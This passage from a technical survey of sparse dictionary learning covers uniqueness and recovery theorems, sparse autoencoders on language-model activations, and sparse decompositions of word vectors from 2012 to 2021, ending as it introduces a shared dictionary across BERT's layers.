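(1 + 1/μ)/2

active features, then every other exact code has more active features. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review this theorem and its consequences.

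If a and b are different exact codes of the same vector, then D(a − b) = 0, so a weighted sum of some of the features they use is zero. Let p be the number of features in this sum, and scale the sum so that its largest weight is 1. The other p − 1 features must cancel the one with the largest weight, which has length 1. Each has a weight of at most 1 and a cosine of at most μ with it, so together they can cancel at most (p − 1)μ of its length. Therefore p is at least 1 + 1/μ. Since a and b together use at least p features, if a uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features, b must use more than (1 + 1/μ)/2.

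The three directions in the plane have μ = ½, which gives a limit of 1.5 active features, so the theorem applies only to codes with one active feature, such as −2f₃. It does not apply to 2f₁ + 2f₂, which is not the sparsest code of its vector when negative weights are allowed.

Below the limit, the sparsest code is also easy to find. The general problem is NP-hard, but Bruckstein and colleagues prove that orthogonal matching pursuit and minimising the L1 penalty among exact codes both find the sparsest code in this case.

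Welch proved that the coherence of an overcomplete dictionary with m features in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). With 1,024 features in 512 dimensions, this bound is 0.031, so the guarantee can extend to at most 16 active features. Random directions have much higher coherence. The largest cosine among their roughly half a million pairs is typically about 0.21, and a common approximation, 2√(ln m/d), gives 0.23.

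| Dimensions | Features | Coherence | Active features guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.031 (lower bound) | at most 16 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.21 to 0.23 (random directions) | 2 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 0.044 (lower bound) | at most 11 |

Noise weakens the guarantee further. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes is unstable in general, and prove that it becomes stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Suppose that the true code has k active features and rebuilds x to within a distance δ. The sparsest code that also comes within δ can then differ from the true one by at most

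2δ/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)).

With μ = 0.031, the bound is 2.7δ for k = 8 and 11δ for k = 16. If δ is a tenth of the length of x, the bound at k = 16 allows an error in the coefficients larger than the length of x.

### Why typical codes are easier to recover

The guarantee has to hold for every code in every dictionary with coherence μ, so it covers the case where all the active features overlap as much as μ allows and their effects add up. In a random dictionary, most pairs overlap far less, and overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. A typical cosine in 512 dimensions is 1/√512, or 0.044. Sixteen active features with coefficients of 1 then change the dot product with an absent feature by about √16 × 0.044, or 0.18, while the worst-case calculation allows for 16 × 0.21, or 3.4.

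Bruckstein and colleagues compared the theorem's guarantee with actual recovery on a random dictionary of 200 features in 100 dimensions. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, so the theorem guaranteed success only for a single active feature. They drew 100 random codes for each number of active features and tried to recover them with orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation. Both methods succeeded with up to 26 active features. When they added noise with a tenth of the vector's length, both remained accurate with up to about 15 active features.

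For large random dictionaries, L1 minimisation goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a narrow range in the number of active features. When m is much larger than d, this range is near d/(2 ln(m/d)). With 131,072 features in 512 dimensions, that is about 46 active features, compared with at most 11 under the worst-case guarantee.

These averages assume that the directions are random and that the active features are chosen at random. A trained dictionary may satisfy neither assumption. For example, features for related topics may point in similar directions and be active on the same texts, which would bring the overlaps closer to the worst case.

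### Unique directions in an unknown dictionary

Even unlimited data can determine an unknown dictionary only up to the order and scale of its features, because the coefficients can change to offset any reordering or rescaling.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, begin with data in which each vector has one active feature. Suppose that every feature occurs, and that a second dictionary of the same size also rebuilds each vector with one active feature. Each original feature is then parallel to a feature in the second dictionary. Two original features cannot be parallel to the same one, because they would then be parallel to each other. The second dictionary therefore consists of the original features, up to order and scale.

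When each vector has two active features, all vectors that use the same pair lie in one plane. Given enough such vectors, two features of the second dictionary must span that plane. The plane of f₁ and f₂ meets the plane of f₁ and f₃ in the line along f₁, so the planes determine the individual directions. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to any number k of active features.

Their theorem requires that no two codes with at most k active features give the same vector. It also requires exact data, coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 1, and k + 1 vectors for every combination of k features. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every vector exactly from at most k features is the original with probability one. The theorem does not give a way to find it.

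The main difficulty is the number of combinations. With 1,024 features, the theorem requires about 1.6 million vectors for k = 2 and about 10³⁶ for k = 16. This much data is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeeded with less. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved that some or all of the original features remain recoverable from noisy data, even if the learned dictionary is too large or the number of combinations in the data grows only polynomially.

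Far fewer vectors are enough if the dictionary is square, with as many features as dimensions. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assume noiseless data in which each coefficient is nonzero independently with the same probability, and positive and negative values are equally likely. They prove that on the order of d log d vectors determine the dictionary. For d = 512, this is an unspecified constant times about 3,200. No method could succeed with far fewer vectors, because every feature has to occur at least once.

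Their proof uses each feature's list of coefficients across all the vectors. Two features are rarely active on the same vectors, so a mixture of their lists has more nonzero entries than either list alone. The sparsest lists we can form from the data are therefore the true ones. Spielman and colleagues also turned this idea into an efficient algorithm, which recovers the dictionary with high probability when each vector has at most a constant times √d active features. The algorithm requires more data, on the order of d² log² d vectors.

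This argument does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries. If the dictionary is square and invertible, each feature's list of coefficients across the data is a weighted sum of the data's coordinates, so an algorithm can search for the list among such sums. If there are more features than dimensions, the true lists are generally not weighted sums of the coordinates.

Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee interpretability. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed patches of natural images to half their dimensions before sparse coding. The learned features looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches gave Gabor functions, so the coefficients had captured the right structure.

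### What nonnegative coefficients change

Requiring nonnegative coefficients removes the sign ambiguity, because reversing a feature would make its coefficients negative. If all features also have length 1, only their order remains undetermined.

The nonnegativity constraint can also make a code unique when the coherence theorem does not apply. For example, f₁, f₂ and f₃ divide the plane into three sectors. Every vector lies in one sector or on a boundary, so it has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active features.

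In other cases the constraint does not make the code unique. Consider the four features (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The first two add up to (0, 0, 1.6), and so do the last two, so this vector has two nonnegative codes with the same number of active features and the same L1 penalty. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on a nonzero share of inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but activate different features on the same input.

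Requiring nonnegative coefficients also creates a problem. If a network uses both directions along an axis, the dictionary needs two opposite features to represent them. Their absolute cosine is 1, so the coherence theorem gives no guarantee. Nelson and colleagues list such pairs among the obstacles to uniqueness. However, the theorem allows negative coefficients, so it can fail to guarantee uniqueness even when nonnegative codes are unique. For example, a dictionary of d perpendicular directions and their opposites has a coherence of 1, yet every vector has exactly one sparsest nonnegative code.

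In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a theorem for nonnegative codes that allows the competing dictionary to differ in size. Suppose that the data are exact, that every combination of K features occurs with varied coefficients, and that small sets of features are far from cancelling each other. Then any dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with nonnegative codes must use at least K active features on some vectors, and at least 2K if it has fewer features in total than the original.

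They give the example of a person who often sees a tree by a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would require a second word to remove the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are therefore more efficient.

### How well network activations fit the assumptions

Dictionaries trained on real activations do not reconstruct them exactly, so theorems that assume exact data do not apply. Nelson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features for 768 dimensions and 40 active features per token. Their standard version had a mean squared error of 0.166 on vectors scaled to length 1, so the missing part was typically about 40 percent as long as the vector. No dictionary of this size can have a coherence below 0.033, which limits the worst-case guarantee to at most 15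 active features, fewer than the 40 they used.

Nelson and colleagues also prove a result that depends less on the worst case, requiring features to be nearly perpendicular only within the combinations that occur in the codes of pairs of inputs. If these combinations are also varied enough, two autoencoders with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same features and coefficients. The possible difference shrinks to zero only as the error does, and in their experiments autoencoders from separate training runs on Pythia still differed in many active features.

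The assumption that features occur in varied combinations also fails in some cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. For example, if their coefficients are always equal, a₁f₁ + a₁f₂ equals a₁(f₁ + f₂), so a single feature in the direction of the sum fits just as well.

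It is more common for one feature to imply another without the reverse being true. Every text about labradors is about dogs, but many texts about dogs do not mention labradors. Let p be the "dog" feature and c the "labrador" feature. Peng and colleagues use the identity

aₚfₚ + a_c f_c = (aₚ + λa_c)fₚ + a_c(f_c − λfₚ),

which holds for every λ; here λ is any nonnegative number, unrelated to the penalty. Both sides use two nonnegative coefficients, and each feature is active on exactly the same inputs in both versions. The data can therefore determine when "labrador" is active without determining its direction. Ablating it would remove a_c f_c in one version and a_c(f_c − λfₚ) in the other, which may have different effects on the network.

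Most uniqueness theorems also assume that the learned dictionary has the right number of features, which nobody knows for a language model. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too few features can still recover the most common ones. Their proof requires that the loss be within a constant factor of the best possible, that the limit on active features match the data, and that, for any two features, each sometimes occur without the other. For a dictionary of size m, the theorem guarantees recovery of every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m, although many more were recoverable in simulations.

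According to the theorem, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to size 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for PCA. A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to be that close, but it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. We would also expect agreement if the training method introduced the same distortion every time.

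### Optimal dictionaries without a generating process

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the assumption that sparse features generated the data. The objective is the squared error plus the L1 penalty, with nonnegative coefficients, features of length 1 and an added constant vector. Dorrell shows that any dictionary at a local minimum of this objective must satisfy certain conditions, whatever the data.

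For two features that are each sometimes inactive, one condition is easy to state. Divide each coefficient of feature 2 by that feature's average coefficient, and consider only the inputs on which feature 1 is inactive. The number

1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the features, must lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios. If the features are sparse and independent, feature 2 will sometimes be zero on these inputs and sometimes more than twice its average. The range then includes everything from 0 to 2, so any angle is allowed.

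If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador", feature 2 is zero whenever feature 1 is inactive. The only possible ratio is 0, so cos θ must be 1 and the two features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both, even if the network represents both. It can instead have one feature for each breed, or a "labrador" feature and another for all other dogs. Researchers have seen both patterns in sparse autoencoders and call them feature splitting and feature absorption.

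Dorrell tested the condition on a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated it on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it when he applied the same autoencoder to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, and to code, so the test can detect a dictionary that no longer fits its data. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and an optimal dictionary need not contain the features that the network uses.

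Peng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about hierarchies. They prove that large enough dictionaries can recover both the general and the specific feature when the two are active together, and they found nested examples such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". Their conclusion differs because their method limits the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty. As in Hoyer's experiment with double bars, merging two features that are active together lowers the L1 penalty. When only the number of active features is limited, merging them has no benefit as long as the limit allows both.

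But the limit on the number of active features must be loose enough. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, a feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. The smaller dictionaries had stricter limits, and the drop in accuracy disappeared when all the dictionaries had the same limit as the largest.

Dorrell's analysis also explains some of the pairs of opposite features in nonnegative dictionaries. When the data vary along only one axis and the penalty is small, the optimal dictionary has one feature if more than half of the data points share the lowest value. If half or fewer do, it has two opposite features, one for values above the median and one for values below it.

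With an L1 penalty, making the dictionary larger can also move it away from the features that generated the data. Merging two features into one lowers the L1 penalty for any vector that uses two features in different directions. In the plane, adding −f₃ to the dictionary gives 2f₁ + 2f₂ a code with one active feature and a smaller penalty, even if the data came from f₁ and f₂. Given enough features, the optimum has a separate feature for each direction from the constant vector to a data point, except for points so close to the constant vector that they need no feature.

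## Word vectors as sums of word senses, 2012 to 2019

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents one word. The numbers are computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. The program word2vec adjusts the vectors so that they help predict which words appear near one another, and GloVe fits them to counts of how often words occur together across a collection of text. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, and differences between vectors can also carry meaning. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

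Olshausen and Field had applied sparse coding to photographs, where each number is the brightness of a known pixel. In a word vector, nobody knows in advance what a coordinate represents, and examining it seldom makes that clear. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) identified the word2vec coordinates on which "mathematics" has its most extreme values. On one of them, the words with the most extreme values were "leukemia", "enterprises", "wingspan", "info" and "booker". Sparse coding offered a way to look for more interpretable directions in the same space.

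### From counts to trained vectors

In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding, which builds sparse word vectors directly from text by factorising a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) instead decomposed pre-trained word vectors. Its method minimised squared error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients, with a small penalty on the length of the dictionary features to keep them close to length 1. The main version allowed negative coefficients.

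The dictionary learned for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors had 3,000 features, and 91 percent of the coefficients were zero. Each word therefore still had about 270 active features, nearly as many as the numbers in its original vector. The dictionary for a set of 50-dimensional vectors gave much sparser results, with 500 features and 98 percent of the coefficients zero, or about ten active features per word.

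Faruqui and colleagues compared the original and sparse vectors on seven tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The sparse vectors raised the average score from 71.0 to 75.2. Requiring nonnegative coefficients and then replacing every positive one with 1 raised the average by a further 0.6 points, so for these tasks it mattered more which features were active than how strongly. The higher scores do not show that the features are meaningful, since a classifier with 3,000 inputs can draw distinctions that one with 300 cannot.

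To measure meaning more directly, Faruqui and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) had designed for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic gives high probability to certain words. In the test, a person sees the top words of one topic together with an intruder and has to pick it out. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so it does not stand out merely because it is rare. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic is incoherent, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted new documents better often had less coherent topics, so a model's fit to the data cannot replace the test.

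For each coordinate, Faruqui and colleagues showed judges four top words and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. One question was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity". Three judges answered 100 questions about the original coordinates and 100 about the sparse ones, with 57 percent accuracy on the original and 71 percent on the sparse. The questions covered only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each of four collections of vectors, so the result may not hold for a typical coordinate.

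### A word's vector as an average over its senses

Faruqui and colleagues gave no reason why a word vector should be a sum of meaningful parts. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, supplied one for words with several senses. (This is a Princeton group, not the Arora and colleagues who studied Llama's neurons in 2026.)

Their example is "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Suppose that someone labelled every occurrence of the word by hand as tie₁, tie₂ or tie₃, and then trained a separate vector for each label. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately

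v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃),

where each weight is the share of occurrences that have that sense. If a quarter of the occurrences were about clothing, for instance, α₁ would be ¼. This is surprising, because the programs that produce word vectors are highly nonlinear.

The argument starts from a simplified model of how text arises. Each short window of text has a topic vector c, which comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Given c, the window's n words are independent, and the probability of the word w is

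exp(c · v(w)) / Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Words whose vectors point in the direction of c are therefore likely to appear. The argument also assumes that Z(c) is approximately a constant times exp(‖c‖²).

Now suppose that we see one word w and want to estimate the topic. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of c is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v(w),

where I is the identity matrix. If we see the whole window, the expected value is

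(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ × (the sum of the n word vectors in the window).

If we average the whole-window estimate over all windows that contain w, we must get the estimate from w alone. Setting the two equal and solving for v(w) gives

v(w) ≈ A u(w).

Here u(w) is the average of the word vectors in a window, averaged over all windows that contain w. The matrix A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ is the same for every word.

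The windows that contain "tie" consist of clothing windows, match windows and so on, so u(tie) is a weighted average of the averages for each kind of window, with weights proportional to the number of windows of that kind. Multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves weighted averages, so v(tie) is the same weighted average of the sense vectors, as claimed.

The model ignores word order and grammar, so Arora and colleagues tested its predictions on real vectors. They estimated the matrix A from two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual GloVe vectors was about 0.95, compared with about 0.58 without A. The matrix mainly shrinks components along the directions of common words such as "with" and "the", which otherwise dominate any average of contexts.

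They then created pseudowords with known senses by replacing every occurrence of either of two randomly chosen words with one new token. They trained a vector for each pseudoword while keeping the other vectors fixed. The theory predicts this vector from the two words' original vectors and frequencies. With ten such pairs, the average cosine between the predicted and trained GloVe vectors was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

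Even with ten pairs, the squared distance between the two vectors averaged 29 percent of the predicted vector's squared length, a gap of about half its length. A high cosine is also weak evidence for the precise weights, because if one word is twice as common as the other and their vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the predicted mixture has a cosine of 0.89 with the more common word alone.

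Another test used real senses from WordNet, a lexical database that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on which program produced the vectors. For a random vector and three random senses, the cosine would be about 0.1.

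### Two thousand shared atoms

Even if v(tie) is a sum of sense vectors, v(tie) alone does not determine them, because a vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the vectors of all words together, using a dictionary much smaller than the vocabulary, so that different words had to share directions. For example, the topic of clothing makes "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" all likely, so one direction for clothing can represent a sense of each word.

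Arora and colleagues used K-SVD to learn the dictionary from 300-dimensional word vectors that they had trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The dictionary had about 2,000 features, which they call atoms of discourse, and each word could use at most five. Allowing more did not help, because five atoms account for much of a word's vector and further ones get small coefficients that are hard to tell from noise. The method did not constrain the signs of the coefficients, but most were nonnegative. They suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its contexts better than the topics it avoids.

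The dictionary size of 2,000 atoms came from a stability test. When the method was run from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a close match in another. Merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates left about the same number of atoms, so the atoms were not accidents of a single run.

To see what an atom represents, one reads the words whose vectors are closest to it. These are the five atoms for "tie":

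| Nearest words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | results of matches |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera singing |

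The clothing sense of "tie" has one atom, and the sporting sense has two. The wiring atom may reflect the physical act of tying, though none of its six words is about fastening. The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms are often wrong. For "spring", the atoms cover the start of a period, car suspensions, flowers, streams and weather.

About 100 of the 2,000 atoms had no apparent meaning. These atoms either appeared in the decompositions of many words or were not close to any word, and Arora and colleagues used these two signs to remove them automatically. They think such atoms absorb patterns that their model of text cannot represent, such as those due to grammar and very common words. A dictionary can therefore contain features that improve the reconstruction but do not correspond to any topic.

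For a larger test, they collected 200 words with a total of 704 senses and described each sense by eight related words. One sense of "bat" was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The task was to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20 that also included senses of other words. A word had 3.5 true senses on average. When the method picked four, 65 percent of its picks were correct, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Random picks would be correct less than 18 percent of the time. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the method, while the vectors of Murphy and colleagues scored 25 to 28 points lower.

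The atoms account for only part of this result. English has far more than 2,000 word senses, so Arora and colleagues considered the atoms too coarse to use alone. Their scoring rule also compares each candidate sense with the word's full vector.

### A sparse autoencoder for word vectors

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the optimisation for each word with a single pass through a network. SPINE, their sparse autoencoder, is a variant of the k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units. It computes the coefficients as

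z = min(1, ReLU(Wx + b)).

During training, it receives the word vector with random noise added, and has to reproduce the vector without the noise.

SPINE encourages sparsity with two penalties instead of an L1 penalty or a fixed number of active units. The first applies when a unit's average over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit can avoid it without being sparse by taking the value 0.15 on every word, an objection Makhzani and Frey had raised to similar penalties. Subramanian and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, z(1 − z) for every unit and word, where z is the unit's value. It is zero when z is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A unit at 0.15 on every word adds 0.1275 per word to this penalty, while a unit at 1 on 15 percent of the words and 0 on the rest has the same average but adds nothing. At similar reconstruction error, the second penalty made the codes of GloVe vectors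 22 percent sparser and those of word2vec vectors 67 percent sparser.

The resulting features often separate senses, as the atoms do. In the word2vec version, three of the strongest features of "remote" have the top words "villages, hamlet, villagers"; "mountainous, hilly, impoverished"; and "button, buttons, click".

Subramanian and colleagues also ran a much larger word intrusion test, with 300 randomly chosen features for each of six sets of vectors and three crowd workers per question. With SPINE, the majority answer was correct for 68 percent of the features from GloVe and 75 percent of those from word2vec. The method of Faruqui and colleagues scored only 28 and 42 percent in the same test. But Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, later tested that method on a third kind of word vector, fastText, and got 77 percent. (Templeton went on to co-write *Towards Monosemanticity*.)

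| Test | Original coordinates | Faruqui's method | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four collections | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton, fastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 28 and 77 percent. Subramanian and colleagues limited Faruqui's method to 1,000 features, while Templeton used 3,000. Templeton also drew the intruder from the lower half of the ranking without requiring it to rank high on another feature, which may have made it easier to spot. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE with an automatic coherence measure that tends to agree with human judgements, but ran Faruqui's method with its recommended settings. The percentages are therefore not comparable across studies,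 though within each study the learned features scored higher than the original coordinates.

The intrusion test also covers only the words that activate each feature most strongly. If a SPINE unit is active on 15 percent of the 15,000 training words, the judges see four of the 2,250 words that activate it.

Templeton's own method built its dictionary from the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words and 11 directions for grammatical properties such as the plural, rather than learning it. Each remaining word was written as a sparse combination of these. For example, "carbon" was 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil" and smaller terms. The method's score of 80 percent is within the margin of error of the 77 percent for learned features, so by this measure the learned directions are no easier to interpret than a well-chosen list of words.

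*Word Equations* also shows that sparse descriptions can lose information needed to solve analogies. On a standard set of analogies like the one about "king" and "queen", accuracy was 88 percent with the original fastText vectors, 83 percent with vectors rebuilt from an average of 127 active features, and only 33 percent with vectors rebuilt from 20. The short descriptions were easy to read, but much of the information needed for the analogies was in the reconstruction error. Templeton also warns that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar vectors.

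### Naming the factors

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, brought the method close to the form researchers soon applied to transformers. They required nonnegative coefficients and used an L1 penalty rather than a fixed number of features per word, because some words need more features than others. Their dictionary had 1,000 features, which they called word factors, for 300-dimensional word vectors. They computed the coefficients with FISTA, and training took two to three hours on one graphics card.

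Zhang and colleagues named a factor by listing the words with the largest coefficients, giving more weight to frequent words, and looking for what those words had in common. The top words for one factor included "hospital", "medical" and "physician", and those for another included "strongest", "funniest" and "largest". The coefficient of a "female" factor was zero for all the male words they checked and large for the female ones. The factors are not just copies of word vectors, since even the word closest in direction to the "female" factor, "dowager", has a cosine of only 0.56 with it.

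The word "apple" shows how a vector with several senses comes apart. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, print its decomposition as

apple = 0.22 "mobile & IT" + 0.16 "fruit" + 0.11 "organism" + 0.09 "dessert" + 0.42 "other".

The numbers add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the total rather than the coefficients themselves. The four named factors fit what people know about apples and the company Apple, but the largest share, 42 percent, is "other", which covers all the unnamed factors.

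Some unexpected factors had good explanations. "So" has a factor for German words, since it is also a German word and the training text probably included some German. "King" has a "bedding" factor in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, which often mention king-size beds, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" occurs with the top words of the "royal" factor more than 30 times as often as with those of the "bedding" factor. These cases are good evidence that the factors reflect the training text, because nobody was looking for them.

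Zhang and colleagues could not interpret just under 10 percent of the factors. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped words by frequency. The researchers suspect this was partly because they trained more often on frequent words.

Many factors also overlapped in meaning. Several represented the past tense, for example, and tended to be active on the same words. Zhang and colleagues grouped such factors and used the groups to correct analogies. For "wife" minus "husband" plus "policeman", the nearest word was "policemen". Requiring the "female" group to be more active on the answer than on the male words rules out "policemen" and allows "policewoman". Such rules raised GloVe's accuracy on the standard analogies from 72.7 to 78.0 percent. They have an unfair advantage, since they use knowledge of which property each category of analogy is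 about. Still, the gain shows that the coefficients carry usable information about many words, not only the few on which a factor is most active.

### Adding "female" to "king"

The evidence so far came from observing which words activate a factor. Zhang and colleagues also edited word vectors by adding or subtracting a factor multiplied by four, then looked for the word nearest to the result. They scaled the factors because these have length 1, while the word vectors have an average length of about 7.2.

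| Edit | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| king + 4 × "female" | queen |
| good + 4 × "superlative" | best |
| hospital + 4 × "vehicle" | ambulance |
| soldier − 4 × "military" | man |
| kindle − 4 × "book" | ipad |
| unwise + 4 × "negative prefix" | prudent |

Most of these results are what the factors' names suggest. The last is odd, because "unwise" already has a negative prefix, yet adding more of the factor gives a word with the opposite meaning and no prefix.

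Research on analogies gives a reason for caution, because much of the measured accuracy depends on the usual rule that none of the three input words can be the answer. In one experiment in *Abelian Neural Networks* (2021), removing this rule reduced word2vec's accuracy from 73.59 to 20.64 percent. According to *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019), Tal Linzen found that accuracy fell to zero in 9 of 15 categories. Without the rule, the answer is often one of the inputs, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", an example from *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019).

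With the rule in place, a method can succeed without using the relation at all. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) describes a baseline that ignores the first two words of an analogy and returns the nearest neighbour of the third, which can be the right answer. Another baseline moves in the opposite direction from the one the analogy calls for, and it can also succeed if few other words are nearby.

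The same could happen with the edits. If "queen" is already the nearest neighbour of "king" and the search excludes "king", many small changes to the vector for "king" would return "queen". Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the search could return the starting word. Their edits are not tiny, however, since adding four units at right angles to a vector of length 7.2 turns it by 29 degrees. A good control would add other factors, or random vectors of the same length, and count how often the search still returns "queen". Zhang and colleagues give eight examples but no success rate for randomly chosen words.

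The dictionary also makes some of the successes likely. "Queen" is one of the top words of the "female" factor, so training had already used this factor to reconstruct the vector for "queen". Adding the factor to "king" therefore adds a component that "queen" is known to contain. The edit still tests whether the remaining parts of "king" and "queen" are similar enough for the sum to land near "queen".

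If word vectors are sums of components of meaning, the reason may lie in the text they are trained on. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) uses co-occurrence statistics to derive why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The relation holds to the extent that the pair "man" and "queen" occurs in the same contexts as the pair "king" and "woman", after corrections for statistical dependence within each pair. A regular pattern in how people use words is then enough for the arithmetic to work.

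The subtractions remove a fixed amount of a factor, so they are not ablations either. If the coefficient of "military" in "soldier" is smaller than four, subtracting four units leaves a negative amount, which the nonnegative decomposition does not allow.

The edits test only the geometry of the word vectors, that is, where an edited vector lies relative to other vectors. No network then computes anything from the edited vector, not even the predictions of neighbouring words used to train the vectors. Cunningham and colleagues later edited activation vectors inside a running transformer, where an edit can change what the model predicts.

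Zhang and colleagues point out another limitation of word vectors. Each word has one vector for all its occurrences, so "apple" has the same mixture of fruit and technology in a recipe as in a phone review. A transformer computes a new vector for every occurrence. Zhang and colleagues reported preliminary results suggesting that their method also worked on several transformer models.

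## Yun et al. 2021: one dictionary for all layers of BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Unlike a word vector, its vector for "apple" depends on the context and changes from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues studied the version with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, which produces 1,200 vectors for a passage of 100 tokens. Two of the researchers, Yubei Chen and Olshausen, had worked on the 2019 study of word vectors. BERT's attention can use the surrounding words to determine which sense of a word applies, and a dictionary might show at which layer this happens.

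Most research on BERT's vectors at the time used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors from one layer to predict a known label, such as each word's part of speech. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but a probe can't find a pattern that nobody thought to label. Yun and colleagues proposed dictionary learning as a way to find such patterns because it needs no labels.

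### Why the layers share a dictionary

Each layer of BERT adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of what the first layer added should still be present at the twelfth. Yun and colleagues therefore expected the vector at any layer to be a sum of components from all the layers below, and they learned a single dictionary from the vectors of different layers. They call the dictionary's features transformer factors.

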